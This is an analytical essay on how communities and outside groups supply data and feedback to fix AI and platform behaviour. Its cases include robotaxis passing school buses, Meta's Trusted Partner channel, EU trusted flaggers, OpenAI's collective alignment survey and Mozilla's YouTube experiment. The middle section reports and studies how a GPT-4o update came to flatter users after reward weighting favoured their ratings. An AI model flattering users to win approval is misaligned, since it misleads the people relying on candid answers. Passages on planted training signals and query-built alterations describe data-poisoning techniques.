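Freelancers who plant a dash can pick the rarest symbol they can find, but a community has to work with whatever the system gets wrong. Hardt and colleagues mention a closer case, in which a group wants people from a vulnerable subpopulation to get a good outcome. The signal is then membership in that subpopulation, which the group can't make rarer. If the subpopulation makes up 1% of the ordinary data, and those data strongly favor a different outcome, the group needs about 9% of the training data to guarantee 90% success. That is nine times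 the subpopulation's share, so its members could not supply it by contributing one example each.

A planted signal also trains a model to give the same answer every time the signal appears, which is rarely what a community wants. A toxicity filter that passed every comment containing the word "gay" would fully succeed by the theorem's measure, but it would let through all the abuse containing that word. LGBTIQ people need the filter's answer to depend on the rest of the sentence. Likewise, a robotaxi that stopped for every school bus, even one with its lights off, would never pass one illegally, but it would often block the road. To teach a distinction, a group needs examples from both sides of it, including difficult ones near the boundary.

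The résumé experiment also used the same dash in training and testing. A school bus looks different in rain than in sun, and no two people with cerebral palsy sound alike, so in cases like these the model has to generalise from its examples, which is much harder than recognising an exact copy.

Battiloro and colleagues also assume that each group is a random sample of the population before it edits its data. Affected communities break this assumption. For example, a speech recogniser fails people with Down syndrome because their speech differs from most of its training data. The mathematical guarantees still hold for groups that differ somewhat from the population, but they weaken in proportion to the difference.

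Finally, the theory assumes that the company will train on the group's data. The job site already has freelancers' résumés, but Austin's school buses were not in any company's training set until Waymo recorded them. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) proposes a method that does not need the company's cooperation, for systems that anyone can query. Members pool their queries to build an imitation of the company's model, use it to find a small alteration that corrects the errors, and apply that alteration to whatever they submit. But the company's model stays the same, so people who don't know about the alteration still get the errors. The method also requires an input that users control, and a school district does not control what a robotaxi's cameras record.

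Communities have one big advantage over the freelancers because the company often wants the same result they do. It can give their examples more weight, create variations of them, or collect more. The company can then increase a group's share of the data itself, so the theorem's percentages are a poor guide to how many people must take part.

### Counting the scenes around a school bus

If a community's examples have to cover many situations, it helps to count them. Suppose that a model needs to recognise a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, and that four things affect how the bus looks to a robotaxi:

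- seven models of bus
- six distances, from 10 to 150 metres
- five light conditions (bright sun, low sun, cloud, dusk and darkness)
- eight traffic layouts, such as an oncoming lane, a driveway beside the bus, or a parked lorry hiding half of it

That makes 7 × 6 × 5 × 8 = 1,680 combinations, not counting rain, hills, children or broken lamps. All the numbers except the seven buses are invented. If each recording took two minutes, the full set would take 56 hours. A half-day of four hours, like the session in Austin's parking lot, would yield 120 recordings, or 7% of the total.

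A sensible crew would do better by driving towards the bus and recording all six distances in one pass. Its 120 passes could in principle cover 720 combinations. But four hours might include only two of the five light conditions, and the crew might manage to imitate only two of the eight layouts in an empty lot. That leaves 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 different passes, which cover 168 combinations, or 10%. The crew would finish those in under an hour and spend the other three recording repeats. An hour on a real street at dusk would then add many more new combinations than a second afternoon in the same lot, which would add almost none.

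The training set does not need to include every combination. A model that has learned what flashing red lights look like at dusk on one bus will probably recognise them at dusk on another. If the four factors did not interact at all, eight well-planned recordings could be enough, since they could show every bus, distance, light condition and layout at least once. But factors do interact, and low sun might wash out one manufacturer's lamps and not another's. Covering every pair of values would take at least 56 recordings, because there are 56 pairings of bus and layout alone. The number needed is between eight and 1,680, and a company can find it only by training on part of the set and testing on the rest.

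The company also has its own footage of common scenes, so a community helps most by recording the combinations missing from it. The district's tickets could have helped identify them, since each video showed a bus, a time of day and a street where a robotaxi had failed. Restaging those scenes with variations would probably have taught a model more than the same number of recordings in an empty lot.

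The other cases can be counted the same way. The London police could film on land, on water and on trains, but the people filming were nearly always trained officers. The Pride statements probably covered many identity words in only one tone.

### Small additions and their side effects

Fewer than 125 résumés changed how a language model treated a symbol, and about 200 playlists changed what a music service's model recommended. Both groups had picked patterns that hardly occurred elsewhere, which made the models easy to change and kept the side effects small. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the recommendations of the fans' song displaced a song the listener would have wanted. The displaced songs came from artists at all levels of popularity.

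A correction is more likely to have side effects because it changes how a model handles inputs that other people also use. These effects can be negligible, and Jigsaw's passages barely reduced its filter's overall accuracy. Euphonia recordings improved Google's speech recogniser, but when Google gave them the heaviest weight it tried, the recogniser got worse for people with mild impairments. A community can therefore supply excellent data and still end up with a worse system if the company combines that data with its other training data in the wrong proportions.

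### Half a billion users and the wrong measurement

OpenAI had plenty of data when it made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025. About 500 million people were using the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could train directly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Few communities will ever have that much data or such easy access to a training pipeline.

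During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

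In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.7 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid answer wins 0.88 to 0.725. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins 0.825 to 0.80, even if nobody meant to reward flattery.

Collecting more ratings would not have helped, because more data reduces random error but cannot correct a measurement that is wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones. With 100 ratings of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, and a careful engineer might ignore it. With a million of each, users clearly prefer the flattering answers, and training will push the model towards them. OpenAI itself concluded that it had focused too much on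 short-term feedback. A person who enjoys hearing that an impulsive decision is brave will click thumbs-up that evening, but may regret the decision a month later, when no one asks for a rating.

The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so this was a poor way to find out whether training on ratings had taught it bad behaviour. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery.

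Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, because the test results were good and the testers had only an impression. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. OpenAI has since said that doubts like these can block a release even when test results look good, and that it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

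The ratings may not have been the main cause of the fault. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company has not published a test with only the ratings removed. Still, a few testers who talked to the model at length came closer to identifying the fault than the ratings did, because they judged how the model behaved and not just whether they liked its answers.

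## Who decides whether outside data is used

Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update that made its model flatter users, but others at the company decided whether to release it. Communities that offer data have even less power, because a company can usually leave their data unused without breaking any rule. What a community can insist on depends on whether the company has a duty to receive data, to answer the people who sent it, or to fix the behaviour they complained about. Companies and lawmakers have accepted the first two duties more readily than the third.

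### Where contributions get lost

Contributions can fail even when a company has asked for them, as happened in Meta's Trusted Partner programme. Civil-society groups in the programme report harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram through a channel separate from the one for ordinary users. In February 2023 it had 465 member organisations in 122 countries. *Safety at Stake* (2023), by Internews, reviewed the programme from the members' perspective. Internews is a non-profit that supports independent media and a member of the programme.

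Some reports never reached anyone at Meta. Meta accepted emails only from addresses on its list, allowed Internews at most six addresses, and sent no warning when a message from any other address failed to arrive. Nobody on either side was responsible for checking that the channel still worked. At one organisation, the only employee on the list had left, and a newer colleague learned of the problem just before an election.

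Other reports came in a form that Meta struggled to use. Partners didn't know how to mark a case as urgent or which details to include, and Meta blamed some of its delays on unclear reports. Such reports are even harder to use for changing a model. One partner tried to explain that in their country a photo of someone with the caption "kiss him" can be an instruction to kill that person. A human moderator could act on this explanation immediately, but to teach it to a classifier, somebody would have to collect and label both threatening and affectionate uses of the phrase. The partner said Meta wasn't interested in the explanation.

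Meta's staff also prioritize reports by the risk of imminent harm, known violence in the country, upcoming elections and the type of violation, so a report can lose out to more urgent ones. Internews found that Ukrainian partners typically got replies within 24 to 72 hours after Russia's full-scale invasion, while partners in Ethiopia who sent similar reports about the war in Tigray through the same channel waited weeks or months. Meta's criteria are sensible, but they don't easily explain this difference. Internews also found that partners elsewhere did best if they knew a Meta employee they could message on WhatsApp or Signal. One group's results improved dramatically when Meta replaced the contact for that group's country.

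Finally, a company may reject a good correction because it makes something else worse. If Meta trained a classifier only on threatening uses of "kiss him", the classifier would probably remove affectionate posts too. The partner would see the threats disappear, but only Meta would see how many affectionate posts were removed with them.

### Why companies keep control

Partners in several countries reported posts that falsely accused journalists or activists of terrorism, and in some cases the person was killed before Meta acted. Partners need a fast route to getting such posts removed, but a group secretly working for a government could use the same route to remove truthful reporting about that government. Meta therefore checks applicants' backgrounds and requires them to be independent of direct government control. Since 2022 it has also reviewed new partners after three to six months. Manipulated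 training data could do more damage than a manipulated report, because a model that learns a wrong label may repeat the mistake on thousands of posts instead of one.

Privacy protects the contributors as well as the people they report. Partners in authoritarian states could face reprisals if their role became known, and some worried that Meta's own policy staff, who deal with their governments, could see who had reported what. Meta therefore has good reason to keep the list of partners secret. When Internews criticised the lack of transparency, Meta's reply mentioned data protection law, but this was a much weaker reason for withholding its average response times, because an average over hundreds of organisations identifies nobody.

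A company also has to test each new version of a model, because a retrained classifier affects every post it scores, whereas a moderator can remove a single post in minutes and restore it if that was a mistake. The company can reasonably collect corrections, test them together and leave some out. This can justify delaying a correction and sometimes refusing it, but it doesn't justify failing to tell the partner who sent it what happened. Meta could tell a partner that it had tried a correction and dropped it because false alarms doubled, without revealing anything about other users.

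### Did Meta's replies get faster?

Internews heard from 24 partners, about 5% of the total. Almost all of those it interviewed had waited more than a month for a reply at some point, and more than a third had waited several months. Internews itself received one answer after 232 days. It found participants through its own contacts because Meta declined to tell partners about the review. People with complaints may have been keener to take part. Meta objected that the sample was too small to represent the programme and said it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days, but it refused to provide figures that could have settled the dispute.

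The figures eventually came out because of a video from Haiti. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted footage of people trying to break into a police cell to reach a suspected gang member, with a call for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded that after such a delay Meta should have left the video up as newsworthy. In December 2023 it recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responds to partners. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) gives these results:

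| | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces of content sent for policy review | Over 40 | Over 600 |

On 21 June 2022, during the first of these quarters, Internews sent the report that took 232 days. This is consistent with a median of one day, because a median doesn't depend on how long the slowest cases take. By Internews' estimate, the average partner sent a report about every two weeks, or 26 a year. If 31% of those took more than five days, each partner would have had about eight slow cases a year. Even at the 2024 rate, there would be five. So nearly every partner could accurately complain of long waits even if Meta was right that a typical case took a day. Meta's figures would also exclude reports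 from unlisted addresses, since Meta never received them.

The improvement is real if Meta's figures are right, but the number of cases that took more than five days probably still grew. If the percentages applied equally to pieces of content, about 3,700 pieces took that long in the 2022 quarter and about 9,300 in the 2024 quarter.

In 2025 Meta removed more than 60,000 pieces of content because of the Trusted Partners programme, according to its *Human rights report* (2026). If partners reported content all year at the rate of spring 2024, Meta removed roughly 30% of what they reported. The report's section on the programme gives no response times. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, disputes Meta's claim of faster replies, citing the experience of its own helpdesk and others in West Asia and North Africa. SMEX gives no numbers, but Meta's regional figures can't disprove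 SMEX's account because they group Lebanon with Japan and India, and the average could hide slow service in one part of Asia.

The evidence so far concerns how quickly Meta answers. The last row of the table comes closest to showing whether Meta also learns from the reports. About one in 80 of the pieces reported in the 2024 quarter went to the team that writes Meta's rules, and a changed rule also affects later posts. Meta says such cases can lead to updates, but not how many did. It also collected hashtags from partners to improve its detection of harmful content, and during the 2025 fighting in the Democratic Republic of Congo it consulted partners about which false claims to add to a list of dangerous ones. Partners have therefore probably influenced what Meta's systems search for. The 60,000 removed items could also serve as labelled examples, many from countries where Meta has few,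 but Meta doesn't mention training a classifier on them in its accounts of the programme.

### Languages that platforms understand poorly

Platforms can get examples like these without waiting for reports. AfriHate is a public collection of social media posts in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neither. It includes Amharic and Tigrinya, two of the main languages of the Ethiopian conflict. It is unclear whether any platform trains or tests its filters on AfriHate. A company could do so without telling anyone, and the researchers who made the collection have no channel for finding out.

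Publishing the data removes several of the obstacles the Trusted Partners faced. There is no address list, the labels are already in a format a classifier can use, and a company can run a first test without negotiating. But no company has to run that test. A public dataset can go out of date as people invent new coded threats, and it covers only the languages and topics its makers chose.

Meta has taken a different approach to some of these languages, releasing speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages in 2025. Its human rights report lists the models among its responses to the difficulty of moderating some languages and dialects. The models can transcribe speech, but even a perfect transcript of "kiss him" would look harmless to someone who didn't know the local meaning.

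Persistent complaints seem to have had more effect on how Meta handles Arabic. For years, civil-society groups told Meta that Arabic dialects differ too much to treat as one language. According to SMEX, Meta has now tested a system, in connection with the war in Sudan, that identifies a post's dialect and sends it to a reviewer who is likely to understand it. SMEX asks whether Meta will use it elsewhere. Meta accepted the groups' point without necessarily using any data from them. A reviewer who knows the dialect may help more than a few thousand extra training examples.

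### Priority for trusted flaggers in the EU

Meta can change or close its programme at any time, but the EU has made a similar arrangement law. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a national regulator can name an organisation a "trusted flagger" for a particular kind of illegal content, such as hate speech. The organisation must show that it has the necessary expertise, is independent of the platforms, and reports accurately and objectively. Platforms must then give its notices priority and decide on them "without undue delay", as the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Trusted flaggers*.

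The law also requires flaggers to publish a report on their notices at least once a year, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Regulators can suspend or revoke a flagger's status if its notices are inaccurate or poorly supported, according to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers under the EU Digital Services Act* (2026). This system handles the risk of manipulation better than letting each platform choose whom it trusts, because a platform can't drop a flagger merely for causing it trouble.

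Priority affects only the order in which a platform handles notices, and the platform still decides what to do with each one. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* stresses that flaggers only notify platforms of content they consider illegal. Article 16 of the act requires a platform to tell the sender of a notice what it decided. Neither that article nor the one on trusted flaggers requires a platform to retrain a classifier, change a rule or look for similar posts. If a flagger reported 500 posts containing the same coded threat, a platform could promptly remove them all, answer every notice and comply with both articles while its filter still missed the next post containing that threat.

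In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how the mechanism should work. According to the Commission's description in *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), they cover how trusted status is awarded and lost, what flaggers' reports contain, and what platforms need to do to handle notices quickly. The description does not mention learning from the notices.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to imposing a duty to learn from notices. They require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. Suggested measures include adapting algorithms and changing how a platform works with trusted flaggers. A regulator could use 500 similar notices as evidence that a platform had failed to reduce a risk it knew about. But the platform could choose a remedy other than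 changing its algorithms, such as hiring more reviewers.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU accounts linked to EU-sanctioned pro-Russian influence actors* reports that a group called WHAT TO FIX notified Meta several times that accounts linked to people under EU sanctions still seemed able to use its tools for earning money. The group argues that Meta could face penalties under the DSA if regulators found that its handling of the notices reflected systemic failings. Meta replied in July 2026 by restating its general position, and the group was still asking for a fix.

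### A thousand people and OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and compared their views with the rules in its Model Spec. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They didn't read OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

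The 80% agreement rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, a model choosing at random would have agreed with people half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences before it was given the Spec, so it may have agreed with people for reasons largely unrelated to the document. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants couldn't raise a problem the company hadn't thought of.

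OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that people wanted ChatGPT to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants to check that it had understood them.

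One adopted change mostly clarified an existing rule on political persuasion. The Spec already allowed persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces, makes clear that this covers content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it is about.

OpenAI did not adopt two requests for larger changes. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected the first because it risked large-scale, individualised political targeting, and postponed the second pending more research and product work.

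The refusal on political content is easy to defend. A participant who sees one message adapted for a group such as retired farmers may reasonably find it harmless. The danger comes from somebody sending a million messages, each adapted to its reader, and the survey never asked participants to consider that risk. OpenAI knew something relevant that they didn't. But the company also wrote the rules, chose the questions and judged the answers, and participants who still disagreed after hearing its reasons had nobody to appeal to.

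The adopted wording can at least reach the models, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation. OpenAI also released the participants' responses for others to study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) added another dataset, which pairs disputed prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers. Other developers can now use the public's views, including those OpenAI declined to adopt.

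### What each lever can compel

To get a company to respond, Trusted Partners rely mainly on goodwill and publicity, trusted flaggers rely on the law, and OpenAI's participants rely on the company's promise to consider their views. Contracts and open systems are two other ways to get a response.

| Lever | Receiving data | Answering | Fixing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes, if the company signs | Yes, by an agreed date | Possible, but a company has to want the data badly |
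| Law | Yes, for notices of illegal content in the EU | Yes, for the same notices | Yes, for some unsafe or illegal behaviour |
| Publicity | Companies may open a channel | Often, though not always with useful information | Sometimes, for faults that many people notice |
| Open system | Contributors need no permission to use their data | Depends on the maintainers | Contributors can repair their own copy |

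Contracts are the most flexible. The agreements that companies sign for the Illinois speech recordings already control how they store and use the data. A school district could similarly lend its buses on condition that the company replies within three months, sets aside some recordings as a test and shares the result. Few companies would promise a particular improvement, since they can't know in advance whether the data will produce one, but a promise to run a test is easy to keep. The difficulty is bargaining power. The Trusted Partners contribute skilled work to Meta without pay for it, yet Meta wouldn't disclose to Internews even whether it had a target for replying to them. (Meta does make donations to about half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, but not as payment for reports.)

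The law can require a company to fix a fault, but it usually doesn't specify whose data the company must use. Waymo's recall and California's exclusion zones, for example, required robotaxi companies to act but not to train on anyone's recordings. This is mostly good, because a company required only to use a community's data could train on every recording and still leave the fault in place. But many faults break no law. A dictation program that gets half of someone's words wrong may be useless to them and still be legal to sell, and they then have to find other ways to influence the company.

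Public pressure worked slowly on Meta. Internews asked for response times in June 2022 and didn't get them. The Oversight Board made its recommendation 18 months later, and Meta complied, although such recommendations aren't binding. Meta had already committed to dealing with the Board in public, so refusing it was more awkward than ignoring a non-profit. Public pressure worked much faster on OpenAI after the flattering update, but few communities can count on that much attention.

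Open systems make a community less dependent on a company, but they don't compel the company to do anything. Anybody can train an open classifier on AfriHate and run it on a forum they control, and Wikipedia's volunteers could stop a bot that was deleting good edits, but neither would change what Facebook removes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should supply data for a system and also have a say in its objectives, infrastructure and design. On Facebook, that would mean letting Ethiopian groups help decide how many affectionate posts the filter may wrongly remove for each death threat it catches. More data from these groups could reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to decide how to trade one against the other.

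## How outsiders can check that behaviour changed

A contract or a law is of little use to a community that can't tell whether the company complied. A school district that lends its buses needs to know whether the company used the recordings, whether the cars now behave better around buses, and whether the recordings caused the improvement. The answers can differ, and each question needs its own evidence:

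| Question | Best evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company use the data? | Records of training and testing | The company |
| Did behaviour improve? | Error rates before and after, in similar conditions | Partly outsiders |
| Did the data cause the improvement? | Tests of two versions that differ only in whether they had the data | The company |

Outsiders have the best chance of answering the question about behaviour, because it happens in front of them.

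### Counting weeks without an illegal pass

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the letter in which the district asked Waymo to pause, reported an average of 1.5 illegal passes a week. If passes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × weeks). At 1.5 a week, the chance of two weeks with none is e^(−3), or about 5%, so two school weeks without an illegal pass after an update would be fairly good evidence that the rate had fallen.

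The district would have to choose the two weeks in advance, though. A 36-week school year contains 18 separate two-week periods, so about one of them would be clear by luck even at the old rate, and a company could point to it afterwards.

Showing that the problem has almost gone takes far longer. If parents want 95% confidence that the rate is below one pass per school year, the district needs about 108 weeks without a pass, or three school years. A fleet that averaged one pass every 36 weeks would have a 5% chance of going that long without one, since e^(−108/36) is also e^(−3). A single pass during that time would raise the requirement to about 171 weeks.

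Waymo finished installing its update on 17 November 2025. By 19 January, about six school weeks later, the public record contained six or seven more passes, against nine expected at the old rate. At that rate, there is about a one in five chance of seeing six or fewer, so these weeks are poor evidence of improvement. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a pass on 25 March, and none from the nine weeks before it seems to have become public. About eight of those nine were school weeks, and at the old rate the chance of eight school weeks without a pass is about six in a million. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone studying the dates would pick out the longest gap, but something had almost certainly changed.

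Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. If the district's records confirm this, Waymo had gone about 21 school weeks without a citation by early November. That would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about five passes per school year, but the true rate could still be two or three.

These figures hold only if passes are independent. Passes may come in clusters, for example because a driveway on one route hides the bus every morning. If they always came in threes, 1.5 passes a week would mean an average of one cluster every two weeks, and the chance of two weeks without a pass would be 37% rather than 5%.

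They also assume that the cars meet the same number of stopped buses each week, which isn't true when schools close for holidays. Waymo received no tickets for two weeks after it finished the update, but Thanksgiving fell in one of them. If the schools closed for that whole week, the district had only one week of evidence, and at the old rate any single week has a 22% chance of passing without a ticket.

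A growing fleet distorts the count in the other direction. If a new version halved the failures per bus encountered while Waymo doubled its fleet, the district would still record 1.5 passes a week and might conclude that the update had failed. Waymo's service area in Austin had expanded to 140 square miles by the time of the March incident, according to Talk1370. Waymo could also lower the count by sending its cars down other streets, which would protect children without improving the driving.

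One version of the software is also unlikely to stay in use for 108 school weeks. If Waymo released four versions in a school year, each would be in use for about nine weeks, and nine weeks without a pass would rule out only rates above 12 passes a year. The district could pool the records of several versions to cover more weeks, but the newest version might have a fault that the others lacked.

Counting illegal passes per stopped bus would solve several of these problems. Waymo has the figures for its own cars, but the district's cameras presumably also film the robotaxis that stop, so staff could estimate the rate by counting those in a sample of the footage. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses without illegally passing any, the district could be 95% confident that they illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000, though it wouldn't know why the rate was so low.

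### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

A randomised experiment can separate an update's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. YouTube gives people several ways to reject a recommended video, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a large randomised experiment without YouTube's help to test whether they work.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes an experiment in which 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension between December 2021 and June 2022. The extension randomly assigned them to one of six groups. Five groups saw an extra "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as "Dislike". In the fifth, the control group, it sent nothing. The sixth group saw no extra button, so that Mozilla could check whether an easier button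 made people give more feedback.

In total, 6,147 people rejected at least one video. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and 24 research assistants judged about 44,000 of the pairs. They called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The table combines the rates that Tubefilter (2022) reported with the reductions in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*:

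| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among the judged pairs | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The 39% is much higher than the rate people experienced, because Mozilla had used a model to pick many pairs that were likely to be bad. Across all recommendations to the control group, the rate was about 2.3%, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. If the most effective button had the same relative effect on that rate, it would reduce it to about 1.3%.

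Mozilla needed the control group because bad recommendations became rarer over time anyway, perhaps as YouTube's estimate of a person's interests faded. Without that group, every button would have appeared to reduce them.

YouTube replied that the study did not account for how its systems work. According to 9to5Google, the company said its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. The buttons are meant to act on a particular video or channel, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to do*.

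This objection is reasonable because Mozilla's measure could count a similar video from another channel as a failure even if the person had only asked YouTube to drop one channel. But the objection doesn't explain why rejected channels kept appearing. "Don't recommend channel" only cut those channels' share of later recommendations from 0.4% to 0.1%. Some people may have gone back to a channel through a search, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case. Part of the dispute is about what the buttons are supposed to do, and a community needs to agree on that with the company before it measures anything.

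In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found a much larger effect for "Not interested", the weakest button in Mozilla's study. In August 2022 they ran 139 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics. Most of the accounts then repeated one action up to 40 times to remove the topic. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, while "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. No action had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video.

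Both results could be right. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each and otherwise used YouTube as they liked, perhaps watching similar videos, whereas the automated accounts pressed the same button repeatedly. Mozilla's study better shows what ordinary people get from the buttons, and the automated accounts show what a very determined person might achieve. Each of the automated accounts' percentages for a single topic rests on only 50 recommendations. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American users and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

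Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a more tightly controlled test of TikTok. They copied an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that all of them started out the same, and then made each one behave differently. Marking videos "Not Interested" usually reduced an unwanted topic more than skipping them did. When accounts began watching the topic again, it often returned and dominated the feed. This may not be a fault, since someone who watches cooking videos to the end may want more of them.

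Such findings go out of date quickly, a problem that *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) names in its subtitle. YouTube has since added a custom feed that people describe in their own words, but it runs alongside the old recommendations, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*. In March 2026 the company was still directing people to the buttons that Mozilla had tested. Nobody seems to have repeated Mozilla's experiment to see whether the buttons work better now.

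None of these experiments can show whether a platform trained its model on the rejections, because a recommender can use a rejection as another input about a person and change that person's feed without any change to its weights.

### Tests that a community keeps

Randomised experiments suit websites because anyone can open an account. A school district can't randomly assign software to robotaxis, so it needs another kind of test. It should keep the test's contents secret until the company finishes its new version.

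Suppose the district had planned 100 scenes with school buses, given Waymo recordings of 60 and kept back the other 40. It would have revealed the 40 only after Waymo had finished a new version and agreed not to change it. Facebook got its score of 0.96 on the Christchurch video without this safeguard. The 40 scenes should also use different streets, weather and buses from the other 60.

Both the old and the new version should be tested on the secret scenes. If the old one failed 12 of the 40 and the new one failed three, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the two versions were equally likely to fail. Testing this way is much quicker than waiting for incidents on the road. But a perfect score on 40 scenes would show only that the failure rate on scenes like these is probably below about 7%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 scenes without a failure.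 The district would also have to keep replacing scenes, because engineers who have seen them can fix those particular failures.

With some products, a community can run the test itself. People with cerebral palsy could hold back a set of sentences from the training data and dictate them to every new version of a dictation program. They would need to know which version they were using, though, because undisclosed updates like those to Google's toxicity filter would make their comparisons unreliable.

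To check a car, outsiders need the company to replay the recordings in a simulator or drive the scenes on a closed course. The company should do this before release, when a failure harms nobody and it can still hold the version back. Firefighters or bus drivers could judge the results without being told which version was driving, so that they don't favour the one they helped improve.

A good result would still not prove that the community's recordings caused the improvement. To show that, the company would have to train two models that differ only in whether they had the recordings, and give both the secret test. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) uses pairs like this to compare methods of detecting training data. The company should train each model several times, as Jigsaw's engineers did with their toxicity filter, because two runs on the same data can produce slightly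 different models. This could be affordable if the company adds the recordings in a short final stage of training, but probably not if it has to train a large model from scratch each time.

A version history would be much easier to provide. The company would publish the number, date and purpose of each release, and every incident report would include the version that was running. With that information, the Austin district could have told in November 2025 which passes were by cars that already had the update and which were by cars still waiting for it. Dates and version numbers reveal very little about the software details a company might want to protect.

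Other evidence will stay inside the company unless someone independent can examine it. In the federal investigation in Austin, for example, the NTSB's preliminary findings include a robotaxi's exchange with its remote adviser, which no camera on a bus could have recorded. The NTSB says Waymo and the school district are both parties to the investigation.

Federal investigators take up few cases, however, so people whom a dictation program misunderstands can't count on an investigation. They could instead require an auditor in the contract under which they supply their recordings. The auditor could keep the company's secrets and publish only the versions tested, the number of failures, and whether the training data included what the community had sent.

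### Proving what a model was trained on

An auditor still has to trust the records the company provides, so researchers have looked for ways to detect or prove what data a model was trained on.

One approach, membership inference, looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular example, such as unusually high confidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this can't serve as proof, because the accuser would have to show that the method rarely gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on the data. Measuring this would require training comparable models without the data, which is too expensive for large models.

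One recommended method is to plant a random piece of text, known as a canary, in the data before releasing it. For example, a community could pick one of 1,000 random numbers, put it in its text and keep the other 999 secret. A model that hadn't been trained on that text would have only a one in 1,000 chance of rating the planted number as more likely than all the others.

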